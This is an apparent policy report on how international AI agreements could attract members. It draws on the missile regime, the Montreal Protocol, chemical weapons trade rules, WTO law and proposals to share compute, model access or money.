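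**South Korea** accepted a 180 km limit on the range of its missiles in 1979 in return for American missile technology. It wanted a longer range after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. In 2001 the United States agreed to raise the limit to 300 km, and South Korea joined the regime. Russia, another member, later built the first stage of South Korea's first space launcher. South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, which gave the United States far more leverage than supplying rocket parts could.

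In all four countries, elected civilians had recently replaced military or minority rule, or were about to, and all four wanted better or continued relations with the United States, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of space cooperation added. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) attributes the regime's successes to export barriers combined with American pressure and inducements. Export barriers made the programmes slower and more expensive, and cooperation gave leaders something to show at home for cancelling them. The same offer did not stop missile programmes in Iran, North Korea or Pakistan, and India kept its nuclear missiles when it joined the regime in 2016.

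### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020, involve much lighter commitments. They are non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories promise to act peacefully, publish scientific data and help astronauts in distress. They also accept that extracting lunar resources is not in itself a claim to territory, a view that suits American mining companies. A country must sign before it can take part in Artemis, the American programme to return people to the Moon.

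Vietnam became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 28 October 2026 (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Twelve of the 17 parties to the Moon Agreement have also signed the Accords. Six months after signing them, Saudi Arabia gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement.

This growth is impressive, but much of it is due to how little the Accords demand. Countries can sign without having a space programme, and signatories may or may not take part in Artemis, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026). Valuable places in the programme depend on separate deals. In 2024, for example, NASA promised Japan two seats on Moon landings in return for a pressurised rover. China and Russia have not signed, but signatories can still work with them, and Thailand, Senegal and Serbia have also joined the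 planned Chinese and Russian lunar base. The Accords suggest that a leading state can spread its preferred rules quickly among its friends by offering them a chance to take part in its programme, but they are not evidence that such an offer would persuade a rival to accept inspections.

### What would carry over to AI

Tying payments and votes to use would be practical for AI, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can measure how much each country uses it. States would gain influence as they came to rely on the service. But votes based on use would be a poor way to set safety limits, since the heaviest users would control the decisions and might have the most to lose from a pause. An AI agreement could use such votes to run a shared service and leave safety decisions to a separate body.

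An AI agreement could also be temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation. States could then start before settling how to divide AI's long-term benefits, and weaker members would have a reason to accept unequal terms at first. The leading state would have to expect that refusing to renegotiate would leave it worse off, as it would have left the United States once Europe could build satellites.

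An AI supplier can only partly separate a useful service from the dangerous equipment behind it. Access to a model resembles a satellite circuit in that the supplier keeps the machine and can cut off a customer. But unlike a telephone call over that circuit, which does not help the caller build a satellite, a model's answers can help a rival train a similar model or carry out a cyberattack.

Scarcity is the hardest feature of Intelsat to reproduce with AI. European countries joined Intelsat because in 1964 they had no other way to get a global satellite network, whereas a country without access to the best American model can buy a slightly weaker one elsewhere or download an open-weight model. Advanced chips are scarcer and would be a stronger inducement, at least until other countries learned to make them. The United States and China could make frontier AI scarce again if both restricted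 what they supply to outsiders, but they would first need an agreement with each other.

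## Making market access depend on membership

Members of an agreement can also make access to their markets an excludable benefit. If they all refuse to trade in certain goods with outsiders, a state that stays out loses customers and suppliers. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), environmental treaties commonly restrict members' trade with outsiders, unless the outsiders meet the treaty's requirements anyway.

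Restricting trade with non-parties will persuade states to join only if losing access to the market would hurt them, officials can recognise the restricted goods, and members are willing to give up some trade. The two leading precedents concern chemicals, which inspectors can weigh and test.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 4*, the protocol's text on trade with non-members, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from those countries starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Members also had to list products containing these CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing them from non-members. Finally, they had to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them.

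The ban exempted non-members that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it, and UNEP records that members applied this exemption to Colombia. A member that rejected a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covered, so each tightening of the treaty renewed the pressure to join.

South Korea is the best evidence that the ban changed a government's mind. Its CFC production was growing and could probably have met all its needs. But according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the country exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, experts advised that CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace, and members dropped the idea of restricting goods made with them. South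 Korea had therefore joined partly to avoid a restriction that members could not have enforced.

The ban was not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help, and they joined after members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. So little of the world market then remained outside the treaty that nearly every other country had a reason to join. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the ban from those of the fund.

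Joining was also cheaper than governments had feared. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont announced that it could market alternatives within five years, given the right incentives. Many users then found replacements that saved money. Texas Instruments, for example, cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year by redesigning how it made electronics. Rabe (2026) points out that the treaty set deadlines without prescribing any one substitute, which encouraged companies everywhere to look for better ones. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

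Nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable AI model, so an agreement to limit frontier AI would require a much larger sacrifice than giving up CFCs did. A trade restriction would have to make up for that sacrifice.

### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, adjusts its trade rules to the danger of each chemical. It sorts the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules:

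- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Members may transfer them only to other members, in small amounts and for purposes such as medical research.
- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Since 2000, members have been free to trade these only with one another.
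- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that is now an ingredient of plastics. Members may sell these to outsiders that certify a peaceful use and promise not to pass them on.

These rules gave the American chemical industry a reason to support the treaty. Its trade association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, a figure that opponents disputed. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Senators also had security reasons to vote for it, but the episode shows how a trade restriction can lead companies that would normally resist inspections to support an agreement.

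It has had less influence on governments that see a military reason to stay out. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the prospect of buying chemicals had little to do with its decision.

Members also had to decide how much of a chemical a product must contain for the trade restrictions to apply. In 2000 they exempted consumer goods in retail packaging and mixtures with very low concentrations of Schedule 2 chemicals. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for products that contain only a small amount of AI, but there is no measure of AI content equivalent to a chemical's concentration.

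### When a trade threat is credible

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that a trade restriction can serve two purposes. The first is to protect members from "leakage", when production moves to countries without limits. A border charge can offset the advantage that foreign producers gain, but outsiders can still free-ride on the members' restraint. The second is to punish outsiders severely enough to make staying out unattractive. Barrett notes that a punishment can be crude, whereas a border charge has to reflect how each product was made.

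Punishing non-members by refusing to trade with them also hurts the members. Suppose ten equal countries each gain 1 from trading with each of the others. Apart from its effects on trade, joining the agreement leaves a country worse off by 4, net of the safety it gains from its own restraint. Members trade only with each other.

If seven of the other nine countries belong, a country that joins gets 7 − 4 = 3. If it stays out, it gets 2 from trading with the other two outsiders, so it joins. If only six belong, it gets 6 − 4 = 2 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it stays out. Membership therefore tends towards everyone or no one. Barrett reached a similar result in a 1997 paper on trade sanctions. A minimum participation clause can help. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified, no country has to give up trade with outsiders to join a group too small to last.

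Once nine countries belong, the last outsider loses 9 if they all refuse to trade with it, but each member also loses 1. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to the others. The outsider may notice this and stay out, expecting the members not to carry out their threat.

Leakage can solve this problem, because members then benefit from excluding the outsider's goods. For example, developers who had to obey an agreement's limits would want protection from foreign competitors who did not, so they would lobby their governments to enforce a ban on AI imports. Chipmakers, however, would have reason to oppose a ban on chip exports, because they would lose sales.

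Trade restrictions can also keep states in a bad agreement as firmly as in a good one. In the example, once all ten countries have joined, a country that left would lose all its trade, so none would leave even if the treaty provided no safety.

Barrett uses a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute as an example of a credible threat. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European tariffs took effect. But Barrett doubts that governments would carry out, or accept as legitimate, trade penalties strong enough to enforce a treaty covering every source of emissions. He recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries,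 each with enforcement that suits it. For AI, that might mean starting with chips and large data centres, which are easier to track than software.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would keep the price of carbon emissions at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Officials would therefore not need to work out how much carbon was emitted in making each product.

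Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated which would join a climate club, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial cuts in emissions was stable. A tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25, and about 5% was enough at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not keep a large club stable. Tariffs based only on the carbon in each product did little to attract members, because they affected too little trade.

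Club members would often gain from charging the tariff, because a large buyer that taxes imports can force foreign sellers to lower their prices. A threat to impose it is therefore more believable than a threat to ban trade completely. But the simulations leave out retaliation. If outsiders responded with their own tariffs, punishing them would be less attractive, especially for a small club.

The simulations suggest that a modest tariff can support modest commitments. Giving up frontier AI is probably closer to the $100 case, at least for a state that expects AI to transform its economy or armed forces. A small tariff might be enough for a state that would never have trained a frontier model.

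### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply trade restrictions to AI through jurisdictional certification, with a new International AI Organization as the certifying body. The scheme has four steps:

1. **Standards.** The organization agrees on minimum rules with national regulators. In one version, states must license the development of models above 10^24 FLOP, companies that use large amounts of compute for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers tell their regulator about their data, methods and hardware before training begins.
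2. **Certification.** The organization examines whether a state has adopted these rules and can enforce them. It certifies the state as a whole and leaves national regulators to inspect companies.
3. **Import bans.** Certified states allow the sale of AI products only if every state in the AI supply chain has a certificate.
4. **Export limits.** Certified states also refuse to sell specialised chips, advanced models and other inputs to uncertified ones. A certificate is necessary for these exports but does not guarantee them.

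Adopting the trade rules could be optional, or a stricter version could require states to write them into law to get a certificate. Under that version, a government that wanted to keep buying from an uncertified friend would have to give up its own certificate or persuade the other members to change the rules. This deals with the weakness in the ten-country example, where each member hoped the others would do the punishing. But Trager and colleagues expect the stricter version to be harder to start, and warn that it could collapse if one or a few key markets left.

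Leaving inspections to national regulators protects company secrets, which makes the scheme easier for frontier states to accept. But it also makes the scheme less reassuring to rivals, because the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator to stop the other's developers.

The scheme also covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues think that companies lead the field and that military limits would take longer to negotiate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that military and security uses often fall outside ordinary national AI law too, and that governments regulate them partly through unpublished documents. A state could therefore earn a certificate for its companies while its armed forces trained a model that no company could legally build.

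### Aviation and the EU's AI Act

The scheme borrows most from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot ground a plane. National regulators impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar or restrict a country's airlines if its government's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related rules.

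In May 2021 the American aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. American airlines faced no such limit and could take the extra passengers. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty was credible because it cost the United States little, and it worked because Mexican airlines badly needed the American market.

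Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of that improvement, so it is weak evidence that certification made flying safer. An airliner is also much easier to control than an AI model, because it has a registration number and must land at an airport.

The EU's AI Act applies the same rules to AI products whatever country they come from. A developer in a badly regulated state can therefore sell in Europe if its product meets the rules, so its government has little reason to improve its own regulation. However, this also means that a careful company doesn't lose its market because of its government's failures.

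The Act's timetable shows how domestic pressure can weaken market rules. Obligations for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They will now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to a statement by EU governments reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The governments said the changes would make Europe more competitive. The delay was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not postpone the separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

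### What an uncertified state would lose

Suppose a country called Arlen has several AI companies but no AI regulator. It earns $2 billion a year from selling AI services abroad and $20 billion from exporting machinery that runs on AI trained in Arlen. It sells 70% of each to states that enforce certification. The organization audits Arlen, finds that nobody checks its developers, and refuses to certify it.

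Arlen's AI companies lose $1.4 billion in sales. If they can put half of the staff and computers behind those sales to other uses, the net loss is about $700 million. The machinery makers have $14 billion of exports at risk, but they can replace the local software with a model from a certified state. If this costs them 3% of those exports, they lose $420 million. Arlen's data centres lose another $300 million in business because they can no longer buy advanced chips.

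The table compares this with a case in which all the chip suppliers still refuse to sell, but the states enforcing the import ban buy only 35% of Arlen's exports.

| Annual loss | Enforcing states buy 70% | Enforcing states buy 35% |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | $700 million | $350 million |
| Replacing AI in machinery | $420 million | $210 million |
| No advanced chips | $300 million | $300 million |
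| Total | $1,420 million | $860 million |

If a regulator and limits on its developers would cost Arlen $1 billion a year, it would seek a certificate in the first case and stay out in the second. Certification therefore has little effect on a country like Arlen until it covers most of the large markets.

Most of the machinery trade survives in both cases because manufacturers can switch suppliers. This keeps the scheme from ruining industries that have little to do with frontier AI, but it also makes the penalty much smaller than the $14 billion of exports at risk. Arlen's AI developers lose the most, and they would also have the most to lose from regulation.

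### How the restrictions could fail

Customs officers don't see downloaded models, so if Arlen's developers release an open-weight model, a company in a certified state can copy it, adjust it and sell it as its own. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and mention techniques for marking digital files that let buyers trace their origin. These techniques help a seller who wants to prove where a model came from, but do little against someone who removes the mark. Governments could still fine large companies that use uncertified models, because those companies have records and offices to inspect.

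Products that contain or depend on AI raise the same problem as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. A car might have Korean driving software, a German engine controller and brakes that an engineer designed with help from a model trained in Arlen. Testing the brakes would not reveal the model's role. A rule covering every such product would depend on paperwork and encourage false declarations. A narrower rule could cover AI services and goods that run a model, but not goods only designed with one. This rule would be enforceable but would exempt a large share of AI's economic value.

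An import ban also protects members' companies only in countries that enforce it. Suppose a certified developer spends $20 million on licensing and safety tests for a model, while its competitor in Arlen spends nothing. The competitor can charge less everywhere else. Companies in member states might then move abroad or lobby for weaker standards. The Montreal Protocol seems to have avoided this. The OECD found very few cases of CFC producers relocating to escape it, though by then nearly every country had joined. Limits on chip exports would make relocation harder for AI developers, because an uncertified state could not easily equip a new data centre.

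Smuggling could weaken those limits. By 1997, illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals had reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. Smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled ones, which the treaty did not restrict, and owners of old air conditioners were eager to buy them. If an AI agreement allowed chips for only some purposes, smugglers could similarly label chips as meant for those purposes when they were not.

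Trade rewards can also encourage the activity an agreement is meant to restrain. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, found that new regional trade agreements increased the use of ozone-depleting substances relative to the Montreal Protocol targets. Certified AI companies would likewise gain a larger protected market, which might attract more investment in AI just below the limits.

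The most serious weakness is that a large bloc can manage without access to the market. Arlen gives in because it depends on foreign customers and chips, but China has its own frontier developers, a huge home market and a growing chip industry. If the United States and its allies refused to certify China, its developers would lose some customers but could continue their work, and China could retaliate or issue its own certificates. Market access could still help bring smaller states into an agreement that the United States and China already supported.

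### Would trade law allow it?

WTO members have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods, and to avoid most import and export bans. Refusing AI products from an uncertified WTO member could break both promises. Most companies sell AI as a service, and services have separate rules. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included electronic distribution, so older commitments may well apply to AI too.

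Trager and colleagues argue that exceptions in trade law would probably permit their scheme. Governments may restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much trade it blocks. They also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

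South Korea failed this test over a rule that made shops sell imported beef separately from domestic beef. The rule was meant to prevent fraud, but the Appellate Body found in 2000 that Korea dealt with similar frauds through ordinary policing. An uncertified state could similarly argue that testing each AI model would restrict trade less than shutting out a whole country. Members could reply that tests of a finished product cannot show whether its developer is secretly training something more dangerous.

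In a 2005 case over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a US ban on remote betting could be necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. Certified states that exempted their own favoured developers would risk the same result.

The closest precedent is a dispute about shrimp, because it also involved certifying countries. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body objected to how the United States had applied the ban. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, had negotiated seriously with some but not others, and had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught using turtle-safe methods. The United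 States then began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered to negotiate more widely, and in 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised version. An AI scheme would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it judged results, allowed different kinds of regulation and gave every state a fair chance to qualify.

Governments could also appeal to national security. Trade rules let a state act as it considers necessary to protect its "essential security interests", but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that panels may decide whether such an emergency exists, and found one between Russia and Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the same defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. A general fear of future AI might not qualify as an emergency. Limits on chips could be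 easier to defend, because a separate part of the exception covers goods used to supply armed forces.

Nordhaus's tariff would be harder to defend, because taxing imports such as shoes doesn't directly reduce the exporting country's emissions. He accepted that governments would have to change trade law to allow it.

Legal risk would matter less as membership grew. In 1997 the OECD noted that no government had ever brought a formal WTO case over the trade rules of an environmental treaty, partly because so few countries remained outside the main ones. The WTO is also a weaker obstacle than it was, because its Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case undecided. This would help members enforce an AI agreement, but would also make it easier for outsiders to retaliate illegally.

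### States without regulators

Certification could penalize poor countries, because a state may fail an audit if it cannot afford AI specialists, even though its companies do nothing dangerous. The Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering has a similar effect. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Trager and colleagues cite the Task Force as a success because the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge, however, that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

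One proposal would let poorer states use the AI organization's own inspectors. A state that used them would still impose any legal penalties, but would not have to build a technical agency. The organization could also train officials and send experts. In aviation, for example, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped Kyrgyzstan correct a serious safety problem after a 2016 audit. This help would make joining cheaper, though states that relied on it might feel that foreigners were regulating their companies.

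An agreement could also give some countries more time to comply. The Montreal Protocol gave an extra ten years to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person. This made joining easier, but *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that the delay made the agreement less stable. The delay also left poorer countries with old technology, and in 1997 African governments complained that imports such as used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on CFCs.

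A ten-year grace period would be far too long for AI, because a country could build a large data centre and train several generations of models in that time. The grace period could cover only paperwork and staffing, and limits on large training runs could apply at once. States without large data centres would have little to regulate under those limits, so the organization could certify them after a simple check and review the certificate if they began to import many chips.

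## Deciding what to share: computing power, model access or money

The threat of losing trade in AI products means little to a country that hardly exports any. To persuade such a country to join, members have to offer it something. Dennis and colleagues sort the possible offers into three groups: the resources that developers use to build AI, access to finished models, and a share of the money AI earns. An offer works as an incentive only if the recipient can use it and members can keep it from outsiders. Ideally, members could also stop providing it if the recipient broke the rules, and it would not add to the dangers the agreement is meant to reduce.

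### Chips, skills and data

A frontier state can give other countries chips, or let them use chips in its own data centres at a discount. It can also train their engineers, share datasets and explain how its developers train models. Several governments could pool their chips in one facility and agree on criteria for who can use it.

Chips need steady electricity, cooling, fast connections and people who can run them, and many of the countries that might receive them are short of all four. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Skilled people often leave for better jobs abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Each resource is of little use without the others, so if a donor sends only chips, they may sit idle.

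Local-language data is also scarce. Most leading models work best in English, and a developer who wants a good model in Amharic or Quechua needs a large amount of text in that language. According to *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, limited data and poor infrastructure leave many countries relying on foreign providers that largely fail to meet their needs.

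Members can refuse to ship chips to outsiders, but they can't easily recover chips they have already delivered. A supplier that shares time on chips in its own data centre can reduce that access or cut it off at once. Training and technical knowledge stay with the recipient for good, and may spread to countries that never signed the agreement.

Development resources are also the most dangerous to share. Under favourable conditions, a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 12 days. A modest gift of chips could therefore enable the recipient to break the agreement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also notes that spreading compute among many states could make it harder to coordinate its responsible use. Cloud companies could check what kind of work customers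 are running, which is another reason to rent out computing power rather than give away chips.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, though it calls the line between them fuzzy. A large shipment of chips is closer to power-sharing, so it appeals to governments that want to build their own AI but not to the states that would have to supply the chips.

### Access to finished models

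A company can offer a model through an app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model on the company's computers. It can also release an open-weight model. In all three cases, the recipient doesn't have to pay to train a model.

Hosted access, through an app or an API, requires no data centre in the receiving country, but it requires devices, an internet connection and local developers who can turn a general model into, say, a tool for rural clinics. It also has to be affordable. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could subsidise access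 instead, though so far they have done little. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI.

A supplier can deny outsiders access to a model it hosts and end a customer's access at any time. It can also log requests, refuse dangerous ones and limit how far customers can modify the model. The supplier can do none of this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

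The main weakness of hosted access is political. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute (CNAS, 2025). A government that wants independence from American technology would have good reason to be wary of such an offer.

### Money

Sharing money requires the least preparation. A country without reliable electricity can spend it on power lines, and a country that cares more about malaria than AI can buy mosquito nets. Recipients may therefore value cash more than chips or model access of the same price. Members can withhold money from countries outside the agreement and can stop future payments to a recipient, though they are unlikely to recover past ones.

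Cash does not directly give the recipient a dangerous capability. A recipient could spend it on chips, but an agreement that controlled chip sales would limit this. The larger problems are political. Governments may not pass the money on to the people it was meant for, and paying citizens directly bypasses the government that members want to sign the agreement. Dennis and colleagues add that money may not satisfy countries that want to take part in developing AI. The money would also be hard to raise, because taxpayers in rich countries already resist much smaller transfers.

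### How the offers compare

The table divides the groups further because each is too broad for a single rating. Having a chip in the recipient's own data centre, for example, is very different from having an hour's use of one in someone else's. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Offer | What the recipient needs first | Can members keep it from outsiders? | Can they withdraw it? | Added danger |
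|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | Power, cooling, connections, skilled staff | Yes, apart from smuggling | Hardly | High |
| Cloud compute | Connections, skilled staff, data | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Training, data and methods | Schools, jobs that keep people at home | Partly | No | Low to high, depending on content |
| Hosted models | Connections, devices, developers | Yes, apart from resale | Yes | Low to medium |
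| Open-weight models | Chips to run them, skilled staff | No | No | Rises with capability |
| Money | A trustworthy way to pay it | Yes | Future payments only | Low |

Hosted models and cloud compute are the best incentives because members can both withhold and withdraw them. But the power to withdraw them also makes recipients dependent, so recipients may be least willing to trust the offers that members prefer. Money is a useful addition for countries that can't yet make much use of models or compute.

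### What one cluster would buy

Suppose members have to choose between buying a shared cluster of 1,000 H100s and spending what it would cost on model usage. At 2025 prices, the chips cost about $31 million. If the building, networking, electricity and staff bring the total to $60 million over four years, the cluster costs $15 million a year.

Dennis and colleagues describe moderate use of an advanced model as a million tokens read and a million written each month, where a token is a word or part of a word. In January 2025 this cost about $18 a month with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. The other figures in this example are assumptions: a commercial host charges $1.50 for the same use of a large open-weight model, and each chip in the shared cluster, running that model, can write 1,000 tokens a second while also reading users' requests.

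| What $15 million a year buys | Moderate users served |
|---|---|
| A leading closed model at $18 a month | 69,000 |
| An open-weight model from a commercial host at $1.50 a month | 830,000 |
| The shared cluster, busy 30% of the time | 790,000 |
| The shared cluster, busy 5% of the time | 130,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of model. For the open-weight model, the cluster serves more people than the commercial host only if it is busy more than about 32% of the time. A region where few people use AI yet would pay for idle chips, whereas usage credits can grow with demand. But a cluster can do things that credits can't, such as training a small model in a local language or processing medical records without sending them abroad.

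Falling prices favour credits that members buy year by year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The owner of a cluster gets some of this improvement by running better software and smaller models, but the chips still age.

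### The Oxford framework

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to design access and safety together. Their paper, published by Oxford University's AI governance programme in December 2025, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars:

- redistributing economic gains
- transferring technology and helping countries build the capacity to use it
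- preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities

The first two pillars roughly cover the options that Dennis and colleagues describe. The third makes non-proliferation part of what benefit-sharing means, instead of an exception that suppliers can invoke later. The paper also sets out what countries in the "Global Majority", a term for most of the world outside the rich West, need before they can benefit.

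A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), turned some of these ideas into proposals for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. India could host multilingual models on its public supercomputers, give computing credits to partner countries and train their officials. The models would be openly available and small enough to run cheaply, like N-ATLAS, a Nigerian language model. Researchers from the Global Majority would review the benefits and harms of AI in their countries after its release. Patent pools, which have made some medicines cheaper, could do the same for AI techniques.

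One way to reconcile the three pillars is to give away modest models that suit local needs and keep the most capable ones under control. This is sensible as long as somebody can identify dangerous capabilities before release. It does less to attract members to an agreement, because non-members could use the free models too, and members could reserve only the computing credits and training for one another.

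### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a more direct exchange. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its allies would start the scheme because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the rules.

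Benefits are meant to compensate states for regulating their developers, and export controls are meant to keep outsiders from building the systems that members have agreed to restrict. Recipients would help design the scheme and choose from benefits that might include subsidised model access, help adapting models, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash. The central organisation would set standards, national regulators would apply them, and international experts and other members would check the results. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

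The proposal's most awkward problem, as O'Keefe also recognises, is that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model parameters it had received. An offer must be generous enough to attract states but of little use to a state that leaves. This favours hosted models and cloud compute, although "dedicated" computing power in a recipient's own territory would be harder to take back. The scheme also works best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may be reluctant to regulate their own military projects.

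In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared a related plan, which he called an "entente strategy", to Atoms for Peace. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even its rivals would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

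The two plans attach different conditions to sharing. O'Keefe would require countries to accept safety regulation, including the United States, and he leaves open whether China could join. Amodei would require political support for one side. A country could meet that condition without limiting any AI, but China would have to concede defeat to do so. The comparison with Atoms for Peace is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the United States gave away much of its nuclear technology before recipients had promised much in return.

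### The AI Diffusion Framework

The most detailed attempt to attach conditions to chips came from the US government. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains its three tiers:

1. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy American chips almost without limit.
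2. Most of the world faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with the United States.
3. Adversaries, including China, remained effectively barred from buying the chips.

The cap limited total processing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the limit at 790 million units on the scale American regulators use, or about 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips did not count towards it.

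Companies could avoid the country caps by accepting conditions. A company based in a second-tier country could qualify for a much higher limit if it made verifiable commitments on physical security and cybersecurity and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights. Its purchases would then not count towards its country's cap. American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build abroad if they followed security rules and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

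The framework had a precedent in the United Arab Emirates. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. This is good evidence that access to chips can change what a company does, though the talks took months and the concessions mainly concerned China. The framework restricted the export of powerful closed models and their training abroad, but only above a threshold that no existing model met, and it exempted open-weight models.

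The doubled cap is the most interesting part for an AI agreement. It would have let a country buy another 50,000 chips, worth around $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, at almost no cost to the American government, because the buyer would have paid. Permission to buy is cheap for a supplier to offer, but it appeals only to the few countries that want more than 50,000 chips and can afford them.

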